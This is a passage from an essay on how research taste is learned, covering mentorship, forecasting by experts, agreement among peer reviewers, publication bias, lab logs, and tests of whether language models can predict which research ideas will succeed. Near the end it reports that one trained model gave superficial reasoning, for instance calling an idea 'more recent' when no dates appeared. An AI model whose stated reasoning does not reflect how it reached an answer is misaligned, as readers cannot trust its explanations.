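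She can also learn by watching other people. Twenty colleagues working at her pace would show her 1,200 more outcomes over the same period, which alone would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. This is probably how people learn in a good department. But it isn't the kind of learning that the strict experience view describes, because the choices and results are someone else's. A reader could learn many of the same lessons from a sufficiently frank written account of those 1,200 projects, and her advantage over that reader is mostly that she hears about the failures.

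### Learning from a mentor

The best-known evidence for apprenticeship comes from studies of prizewinners. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their winning research in the United States by 1972 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. The laureates she interviewed tended to play down the technical knowledge they had gained this way and to emphasize standards of work and ways of thinking, including a sense of what makes a problem important.

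This high proportion does not show that the older laureates taught their students anything. Able and ambitious students seek out the best laboratories, and those laboratories can choose among them. Laureates can also nominate candidates for later prizes, so they can help a former student's career without having improved the student's judgment.

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to reduce the selection problem in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020). They assembled records of who trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They compared students whose mentors later won a prize with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but did not go on to win. The prize had not yet been awarded, so it could not have attracted better students. The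 future winners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars. They did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

That last result suggests that good mentors pass on something more general than a topic, and this may be research taste. However, matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. It would miss the good taste of a student who, before she had a mentor, sensed that one laboratory was about to do something important and chose it over an equally respected one. Taken at face value, the study supports Polanyi's picture of apprenticeship more than it supports learning from one's own successes and failures, because the students would have learned their judgment from a mentor.

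Randomly assigning doctoral students to supervisors would remove the selection problem, but no one has done this on any significant scale. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* did something similar with its new reviewers over four years. All of them received written guidance, and a randomly chosen group also got a senior reviewer as a mentor for their first three reviews. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) found that the mentoring did not improve the reviews they wrote afterwards. This is only weak evidence against apprenticeship, because a few discussions by email or phone are far less mentoring than a doctorate provides.

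### Seniority and accuracy

If research experience improves judgment, senior scientists should predict results better than junior ones. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested this with an experiment in which people repeatedly pressed two keys on a keyboard. The experiment had 15 versions, each with a different payment scheme or psychological incentive. Before seeing the results, 208 economists and psychologists who study decisions forecast how hard people would work in each version, and so did several hundred students and other non-experts.

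The experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Among the experts, though, accuracy was unrelated to citations, academic rank, field or experience with that kind of experiment. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than the non-experts did, but they ranked the 15 versions no better.

Research taste depends heavily on ranking ideas correctly. Suppose three treatments raise output by 1%, 2% and 4%. A forecaster who predicts 10%, 20% and 40% is far off on all three but would still pick the best treatment. Another who predicts 2%, 3% and 2% is much closer on average but would pick the wrong one. The experts' advantage was in being closer on average, which helps less with choosing. Pope makes a similar point in *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, where he thinks people without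 special expertise may give equally accurate advice to a company choosing a website design.

The task was simple enough for anyone to imagine doing, so non-experts had a better chance than they would in particle physics. The result also fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Social scientists rarely write down a forecast before an experiment and score it afterwards, so twenty more years in the profession may give them little practice at forecasting.

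Gong and colleagues compared taste more directly, in management research. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 doctoral students and postdocs to read pitches like those used to train the models and guess which tier of journal had published the work. With four tiers, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The editors averaged 36.2% and the juniors 31.7%. The 4.5-point gap is less than twice its standard error, even when all the ratings are treated as independent, so it is only weak evidence of an advantage. When Gong and colleagues combined ratings by majority vote, the editors reached 41.6% and the juniors 40.8%. The juniors had many more ratings per idea, but junior panels reduced to the size of the editors' panels still did about as well. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic all failed to predict accuracy.

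Editors ought to have an advantage on this measure because it is based on decisions they make, but they may rely more on the methods and results, which the pitches left out. Seniority is also an imperfect proxy for experience, because people with poor judgment presumably leave research more often than others. That should make the remaining senior researchers look better, yet their advantage was small or absent in both studies.

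### How far reviewers agree

Journals and funders routinely ask several experienced people to judge the same work. If experience gave them all the same reliable sense of quality, their verdicts should mostly match. To measure this, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each recommends acceptance. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

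Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Of the 70 measurements of reviewer agreement in those studies, 26 used kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and their average was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend 20% of papers, a kappa of 0.17 means that when one recommends a paper, the other has about a 34% chance of recommending it too, compared with 20% if their decisions were unrelated. So reviewers share some sense of quality, but whether a paper is accepted depends a great deal on who reviews it.

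The remaining measurements estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. They averaged 0.34, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Even that may be too high, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, probably because journals were more willing to publish small studies with impressive results. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines. They connect this with the sociologist Stephen Cole's argument that scientists in every field lack consensus about work at the research frontier, even if they agree about what is in textbooks.

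Judging grant proposals is closer to research taste, because the research hasn't been done yet, but grant reviewers agree with each other about as little. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) reports agreement figures for a single reviewer of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 in the sciences and 0.23 in medical research, on the same scale from 0 to 1. About 0.2 is typical, but the paper also mentions two studies that found much higher agreement.

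In 2014 the programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees to test whether they agreed. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), about half of the accepted papers would have been different in either year if the conference had run its review process again.

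The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. In 2021 they disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each accepted a little under a quarter of the total. If they had chosen that many papers at random, they would have shared less than a quarter of their choices, but they shared about half. The corresponding kappa is roughly 0.35, about twice the average for pairs of journal reviewers. A committee should do better than an individual because it pools several opinions and some individual quirks cancel out.

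### Whether experienced reviewers agree more

The largest study to find that experience helps is *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?* (Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, 2021), which analysed more than 54,000 proposals to two European research programmes. Reviewers who had worked on earlier rounds of the same funding scheme gave scores closer to their fellow reviewers' average. Experience of reviewing for other schemes had no effect.

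The difference between the two kinds of experience suggests that reviewers were learning the norms of a particular scheme, such as how good its proposals usually are and what deserves an 8 out of 10. If they had been getting better at recognising good research, some of the improvement should have carried over to other schemes. Seeber and colleagues treat the average score as roughly correct, so they count moving towards it as an improvement. But this shift could equally be conformity, since these reviewers discuss each proposal after scoring it and see what their colleagues value.

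In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied Norwegian data from four funders, with 89,284 reviews in the main analysis. They had expected panels with more young reviewers to disagree more but found no such effect, though age is only a rough proxy for experience. They had also expected specialists in an application's subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. This may have been because the specialists received the hardest applications, or because people who know a subject well see more in a proposal that is worth arguing about.

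Stable differences between reviewers, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so there was no large group of erratic reviewers whom a funder could retrain or replace. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested whether reviewers' backgrounds predicted the quality of their reviews, using the ratings that editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave to 2,856 reviews by 306 people. Academic rank did not predict better reviews, and neither did having led a funded project or having had formal training in critical appraisal. The odds of writing an excellent review were about 1.8 times as high for editorial board members as for other reviewers. But all the background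 information together predicted a review's rating only slightly better than chance. The journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote bad reviews, which left less variation for experience to explain. The ratings also measured how useful a review was to the editor, not whether the reviewer was right about the paper.

### Low agreement and low accuracy

Reviewers can be fairly accurate even if they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose a proposal's value is the sum of its soundness and its importance, which vary independently and by equal amounts. One reviewer judges soundness perfectly and ignores importance, while the other does the reverse. Any measure of agreement between their scores will be near zero, yet each reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true value, and the sum of the two scores matches it exactly. Some funders choose a generalist and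 a specialist for this reason. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because reviewers who trained in the same tradition may overlook the same problems.

More often, probably, a good part of the disagreement is noise. In that case averaging helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers when the reliability of one is r:

rₖ = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Norwegian Research Council, where r was 0.23, the three or four reviewers who usually read an application had a combined reliability of 0.50. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that it would take 11 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

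In Gong and colleagues' study, each idea received about 21 junior ratings, and the majority vote was still wrong more often than right. Random variation between the juniors therefore can't fully explain their errors. Averaging reduces that variation, but it can't remove mistakes that everyone makes or supply information that nobody has.

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's diagnoses and applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the scores in the same way every time. An expert's past decisions can thus contain better judgment than she shows on any given day. The extraction view makes a similar claim about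 a whole field's decisions, but Goldberg could check his formulas against patients whose category was known independently, while journal editors have no comparable way to check their decisions.

Later citations provide a partial check on reviewers' judgements of machine learning papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence returned to the submissions from 2014 and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers. Rejected papers with higher scores tended to collect more citations over the following years, but scores and citations were unrelated among the accepted papers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and that narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, these reviewers seem to have been much better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, and a researcher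 with five competent proposals and time for two needs to rank good ideas.

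## What does the written record of science leave out?

A frank written account of colleagues' projects could replace much of the experience of watching those projects, but published papers leave out much of what such an account would include. Researchers write papers to convince others that a result is right, so they have little reason to describe the ideas they dropped or how they chose the one that worked. A good deal of their judgment still appears in print.

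### Where judgment appears in print

In a related-work section, authors explain which earlier ideas they consider worth building on and what they think is wrong with the rest. Comparisons against baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat, show how several competing ideas performed on the same task. An ablation table shows how a method performs when its components are removed one at a time, and sometimes the component the paper is named after contributes almost nothing. Authors also list the limitations they are willing to admit.

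Researchers are often franker in other documents. A doctoral thesis has room for a chapter on an approach that failed. In retrospectives, researchers explain why they took up a problem, though by then they know how it turned out. Arguments on forums are less polished, but they preserve predictions that people made before anyone knew the answer.

Some conferences publish referee reports along with the authors' replies, so readers can see people disagree about whether an idea matters. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suggest training models on these reviews. They expect reviews of research proposals to be even more useful, because those reviewers judge an idea without seeing any results. But reviewers agree so little that a model would have to average out a lot of noise. AI may also have written some recent reviews.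 Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, which flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference as entirely AI-generated.

The written record leaves out ideas that didn't do well enough for anyone to publish them. It does show what became of the published ones, which is probably its greatest advantage over a single career. A reader can open a ten-year-old conference volume and check which methods became widely used and which disappeared from later papers. The authors had to choose their methods without knowing this.

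### What never reaches print

The biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) argued in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, that papers are fraudulent because they hide how scientists think, though he wasn't accusing anyone of inventing facts. By convention, he said, scientists present their results as if they had gathered them with an empty mind, and only in the discussion do they ask whether the results mean anything. In reality, a scientist starts with an expectation about the outcome, which determines which observations she treats as relevant and which experiments she runs. Medawar wanted the discussion to come first.

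The expectation Medawar describes is a large part of research taste, so the convention of leaving it out of papers deprives learners of something they badly need. Medawar admitted he was exaggerating, and many papers now state a hypothesis at the start. But researchers can write the hypothesis after seeing the results, and then the reader learns even less about the real order of events.

Whole studies also go unpublished. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 studies that an American programme had run for social scientists between 2002 and 2012. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results, meaning results that failed to support the researchers' hypotheses. Poor work is unlikely to explain most of the null results, because every proposal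 had passed peer review, the programme required samples large enough to detect an effect, and one survey firm conducted nearly all the studies.

Most of the loss happened before any editor was involved. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null studies, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication. Franco and colleagues received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen saw no prospect of publishing one, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other work. The remaining two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller and less representative samples, so readers of those papers would not know about the earlier null result from a larger, more representative sample.

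Published papers also omit details needed to reproduce their results. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, examined 23 machine learning papers for which experts had listed 8,921 reproduction requirements. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. About a quarter of the gaps were missing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training a model. Much of experimental taste concerns details like these, as with the laser builders' short leads. A companion code repository can supply some of them, but it seldom includes the reasons for choosing one setting over another.

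Experiments that nobody ran are the hardest omission to repair. According to *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), chemists tend to choose familiar conditions and reagents that are easy to buy, because these are likely to work. Even a complete archive of their results would therefore contain little evidence about the unfamiliar conditions they passed over.

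### When missing failures reverse a ranking

Suppose researchers publish only their successes. They try type A ideas 500 times and succeed 10% of the time, which produces 50 papers. They try type B ideas 100 times and succeed 30% of the time, which produces 30 papers. A reader who counts papers will prefer type A because researchers tried it more often, even though a new type B project is three times as likely to succeed.

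Publishing even a few failures helps. If researchers publish 5% of the failures of both types, the reader sees on average 22.5 failures of type A and 3.5 of type B. The apparent success rates are then

A: 50/(50 + 22.5) ≈ 69%

B: 30/(30 + 3.5) ≈ 90%

Both rates are far too high, but B correctly ranks above A. Now suppose researchers publish half of B's failures and still only 5% of A's. The reader sees 35 failures of type B, so B's apparent success rate drops to 30/65, or 46%, while A's stays at 69%. Although she has more evidence than before, she again wrongly ranks A above B.

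The reason is easier to see in odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If researchers publish a share s of their successes and a share f of their failures, then

apparent odds = true odds × s/f

When s/f is the same for every type of idea, publication multiplies all the odds of success by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Here the true odds are 1/9 for A and 3/7 for B, so B's are about 3.9 times as high. If all successes are published, the ranking in print reverses once researchers publish B's failures at more than about 3.9 times the rate of A's. For someone choosing between ideas, whether failures are missing evenly across types therefore matters more than how many are missing.

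In Franco and colleagues' data, s is about 0.6 for strong results and f is about 0.2 for null results, so the odds of success are roughly three times as high among published studies as among all studies. Leaving mixed results aside, a kind of hypothesis that succeeds half the time would appear in the literature to succeed three-quarters of the time. The gap in publication did not vary with the researchers' discipline or publication record, or with the year of the study. That is mildly reassuring, but the data included only about 49 null studies, too few to reveal moderate differences. Even if the rates are similar across disciplines, they could differ between competing ideas within a discipline.

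The literature probably leaves out some failures more often than others. A failed attempt to repeat a famous result gets more attention than the failure of an obscure idea, so famous ideas may look worse than they are. Fashionable new methods can look better than they are. Lee describes a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and similar systems. In 93% of them the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines. These papers report the cases where the new methods won, but the cases where they lost mostly go unpublished. Someone who learned the field from its papers could easily pick the wrong method.

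*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues more broadly that a literature short of failed experiments "under-teaches falsification" to the models trained on it. The shortage probably does make a reader too optimistic, and she may persist too long with an idea that isn't working. But if she were equally overoptimistic about every idea, she could still pick the best of five proposals, and she could correct for the optimism if she knew roughly how many failures went unpublished. If failures were left out more often for some kinds of ideas than for others, she would have to know what was missing for each kind.

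Chemists have measured how much a biased record can worsen a model's predictions. Bisht and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and others trained models to predict how well reactions would work. When the training data had the same excess of successes as the published literature, the correlation between predictions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The drop was larger with smaller training sets. They also could not train a useful predictor on published reactions of any type they tried, even with between 37,000 and 190,000 examples of each, while a few thousand deliberately varied examples improved predictions substantially. These models learned from tables of reactions, without the surrounding discussion that a language model reads. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more text of the same kind will make up for what is missing.

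### Getting more failures into print

The easiest remedy is to use the failures that papers already contain. Leaderboards, the public rankings of methods by score, keep only each paper's best result. *MetaLead* (2026) is a dataset that records all the results, including baselines, ablations and variations that failed. A failure can appear in such a dataset without a separate paper about it. Comparing variants within a paper is also fairer than comparing results between papers, because the same researchers tested all the variants on the same task. But researchers still decide which variants to report, and they have usually put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning its rivals.

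For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method and commits to publishing the study before anyone has results. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported support for their hypothesis, against 44% of 71 registered reports. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose the format for claims they already doubt. These reports are also useful to someone learning taste because reviewers judge the question before they can know the answer. The format suits planned tests much better than exploratory work, in which each result determines the next experiment.

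AI researchers seldom publish negative results. *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes this to rejection by journals, the time it takes to write the results up and the few citations they receive. It recommends more funding for workshops on negative results. A new workshop or journal removes only the first of these obstacles, and Franco and colleagues found that many researchers had lost interest.

Such a venue could even make matters worse. If it attracts failures of one kind of idea but not another, it repeats the last step of the example above, where additional failures reversed a correct ranking. The quality of the failures also matters. Lee distinguishes between sound experiments that found no effect, flawed experiments, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. A reader who takes a flawed experiment as evidence against an idea learns the wrong lesson, and Lee warns that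 a large number of careless failure reports could do more harm than the current lack of reports.

### Private logs

Laboratories already have records of many unpublished failures in their notebooks, instrument files and old versions of their code. These records accumulate during the work, so they exist even if nobody thinks a failure deserves a paper.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, reconstructed research decisions from Git repositories, in which programmers save successive versions of their code. Of about 15,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference, only 599 (about 4%) had a public history detailed enough to use. A language model grouped the changes in the code into 13,271 decisions about methods and experiments. The original researchers kept 76.3% of these to the end, replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5%.

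They then tested whether these histories were more instructive than papers. A model saw the first one to three decisions of a project and predicted the next, and another model scored the prediction from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the researchers did. The average score over 134 projects was 1.33 without advice. Advice that a model had distilled from the final papers of other projects left it at 1.33, while advice distilled from the decision histories of 19 projects raised it to 1.62. When Gong, Gu and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each history before distilling the advice, the score fell to 1.35. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the order of events, which Medawar accused papers of concealing.

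This is some of the best evidence that papers leave out something a learner can use, but the similarity score doesn't show that the researchers' next step was a good one. Every project in the collection ended in a paper at a leading conference, so the histories, like papers, leave out abandoned projects. They also leave out ideas that researchers rejected before writing any code.

Even very detailed logs tend to leave out the reasons for what people did. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 118,000 events from three years of files saved by a scanning probe microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. In apparently manual sessions, operators often imaged the same spot again with different settings, and these retries took up 31.8% of the measuring time. Each retry implies that the operator found the previous image inadequate, but the files don't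 record why. Kalinin and colleagues write that the archive contains the action and its outcome "and not the judgement between them". The files also leave out adjustments that operators never saved and many operations that failed.

They propose a "decision trace" that would store the goal, the evidence, the options considered and the choice. An AI agent could fill one in at every step, while people would do so only for consequential decisions, such as stopping an experiment. As Polanyi would point out, a written reason may not be the real one, but a reader could at least compare it with what happened next.

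Real logs are also messier than data from planned experiments. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a deep learning model that predicted reaction yields well from systematic screening data but surprisingly poorly from a pharmaceutical company's historical records. Screening covers combinations of reagents methodically, whereas a company's chemists run whatever reactions their projects need. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) shows that, for the same class of reaction, yields in patents cluster at the high end, while a screening dataset contains many failures. Part of that difference comes from the design of the screening and from errors in dispensing tiny volumes, so publication bias can't explain all of it.

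### Learning from recorded failures

Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model that learned from a laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did. They conclude that a corpus of successes cannot teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis. That is too strong, since ablations, theses and public arguments all contain abandoned ideas, but such cases are scarce and often lack the details that would make them useful.

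The value of failures seems to depend on how many successes a model has to learn from. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a model trained on patents and tried to improve its predictions for one family of reactions. Ordinary fine-tuning on only 22 successful examples reached 54.9% accuracy, no better than the starting model. Reinforcement learning that also used 748 negative examples reached 58.6%. With 220 successful examples, fine-tuning was more accurate, reaching 68.5% compared with 63.2% for reinforcement learning. The negative examples in this test were artificial. On real screening data with few successes, using the failures raised test accuracy only from 42.7% to 44.1%.

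A model can also consult failures without further training. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), Hanchun Wang had one AI agent turn each failed attempt into a short record in a shared bank. A second agent had to accept or reject the relevant records before it proposed its next experiment. On problems in mathematical physics, agents with the bank solved new tasks that all the comparison agents failed, and processed less text.

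*Scientist World* (2026) records about 6,400 hours of research by AI agents. Each attempt averages 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. Several agents attempt the same problem, so a reader can count the failures behind each success, which published papers almost never allow. However, the problems are fixed in advance, so the collection can teach taste in experiments but hardly anything about choosing problems.

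Liu and colleagues tested how much agents gain from a record of earlier failures. They used tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and transcripts of previous agents' attempts. When they asked a model 35 questions about dead ends and rejected alternatives, it scored 15.7% with a paper-style account and the code, and 81.4% with a structured record that included the failures. When they then asked agents to improve on the reference solutions to five tasks, the agent with the failure record made a useful first move sooner on all five. On one task, the agent without it tried a hopeless approach after 19 minutes, abandoned it, and tried it again more than five hours later.

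By the end, though, the agent with the failure record was ahead on only three tasks. On one of the others, it stuck to a design recommended in the record, while its rival found a way of compressing the input that wasn't in the record. Liu and colleagues repeated the two lost tasks with an older, weaker model, and the agent with the record won both. An approach that failed for one researcher may work for a better one, so they suggest labelling each recorded failure with the model that produced it.

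## Can models predict which ideas will work?

Papers leave out many failures and much of the reasoning behind a choice. A researcher can directly test how much judgment a model can still get from them by describing two ideas without their results, asking the model which works better, and checking its answer against the experiment.

### Predicting results in neuroscience

BrainBench was an early test of this kind. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by changing "increases" to "decreases". The task was to pick the original.

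Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models for an answer in words. They calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on 200 pairs, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. People who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on a question still got only 66.2% right.

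Very small models could do it too. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo and colleagues report that a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, beat the experts after learning from neuroscience papers and nothing else. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained from scratch on scientific text in reverse order also matched or beat them. People don't learn by reading backwards, so these models probably picked up statistical patterns in how methods, brain regions and results go together.

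Some of those patterns may concern how neuroscientists write rather than how brains work. Scientists write an abstract after they have the result, so its opening sentences may hint at what they found. A researcher choosing her next experiment has no such abstract to read. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been using either the neuroscience in it or the hints.

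### Choosing between two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task closer to the choices researchers make. Each question states a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and describes two methods without any results. The model has to predict which method scores better across a set of standard tests (benchmarks).

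The questions came from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model extracted the methods and scores from each paper and summarised the methods. It summarised rival methods from their original papers, because papers often describe rivals briefly and sometimes unfairly. Wen and colleagues paired only methods that the same researchers had tested in the same paper, and counted the one that won on more benchmarks as better. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

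In the prediction system, a retrieval agent searches for earlier papers on similar ideas or on components of the new ones, summarises them in relation to the question, and discards the irrelevant ones. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then reads the summaries and predicts which of the two ideas will work better. Retrieval helped only when the agent read whole papers. On 600 test pairs, a GPT-4.1 that had not been fine-tuned scored 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with full papers, which contain the ablations and detailed comparisons that abstracts omit.

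On the full test set, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Other off-the-shelf models of the time, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored about as badly as GPT-4.1 had before fine-tuning, even with the same retrieval. Training on the same pairs raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

The extraction view predicts a large gain from so little training. The weaker model, whose training text ended in September 2021, gained much less from the same pairs, so pretraining seems to have supplied most of the knowledge that GPT-4.1 learned to use.

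But the scores probably understate how good the off-the-shelf models were. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Wen and colleagues asked every question twice with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule. One that answered consistently on 70% of pairs, and was right on three-quarters of those, would score 52.5%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment.

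### Models against experienced researchers

Wen and colleagues started from the hypothesis that people develop this kind of intuition through experience, while models can acquire it more efficiently by reading a huge number of papers and finding patterns that people would miss.

Wen and colleagues gave 45 of the test pairs, all from language processing, to 25 researchers in that field, who had written about 19 papers each on average. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The best researchers on each topic had a combined accuracy of 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates that figure.

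Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The researchers therefore had little shared opinion about these pairs, and the opinion they did share didn't help them predict which ideas would work.

The model did learn something useful from papers, but that supports only half of the hypothesis. The comparison can't show that reading replaces what experience teaches, because experience doesn't seem to have given these researchers the intuition in question. The researchers had also read a great deal. In their conclusion, Wen and colleagues describe human experts as learning from both "reading papers and observing experiments".

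### Memory and surface cues

To limit contamination, Wen and colleagues required every test pair to include at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training text ends. They also restricted the retrieval agent to papers from before that date. The other idea in a pair could be older, though, so the training text may have covered its reception.

Luo and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing a text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, for models with known training data, scientific articles from the training set looked much like articles from outside it. Luo and colleagues infer that models store such articles as general patterns, but the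 result could also mean that the check misses papers that appeared only once in the training data. Their small model trained from scratch is better evidence against memorisation, because they kept the test items out of its training text.

A model could also do well on pairs from a single paper by always choosing the newer idea, since researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also made little difference to accuracy.

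They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible cues and kept 289 for testing. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. So it relied on some of these cues, especially complexity and specialisation, but it still got most pairs right when a cue didn't point to the winner.

The cleanest test used 35 ideas from a separate study of AI-written research ideas. None had appeared online, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better of the two in 21 pairs (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

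### A smaller model and a narrower skill

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Srujan Mule, Aniketh Garikaparthi and Manasi Patwardhan tested whether a far smaller model could learn to make such forecasts. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards in natural language processing. For each pair, the model had to predict which idea would do better on a particular leaderboard.

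Mule and colleagues tested models on 869 held-out pairs of ideas and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the ideas in both orders, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 20% to 77.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning, far above chance. The fine-tuned model got 71% of the pairs right when the two ideas' scores were about one standard deviation apart, and about 85% when the gap was two or three.

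The held-out ideas came from the same years and leaderboards as the training ideas, so this test required little foresight. A harder test used 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. On these pairs, the small fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both were still well above guessing, but the small model no longer beat GPT-5. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to language processing.

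Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, rewarding it for naming the right winner. A version that had first seen a few explanations taken from papers improved from 37.5% to 71.4%. Direct fine-tuning reached a higher score, 77.1%, but the skill learned through reinforcement learning transferred better to other test sets. The best model trained with reinforcement learning scored 49.1% outside language processing, and 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set, where the directly fine-tuned model scored 63.4%.

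The written reasoning may have contributed little to these gains. Like Polanyi's skilled people, these models predicted better than they explained. One version stopped producing coherent reasoning partway through training and still reached 72.7% on the main test. The version that transferred best often shortened its reasoning to superficial remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

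### Newer models without fine-tuning

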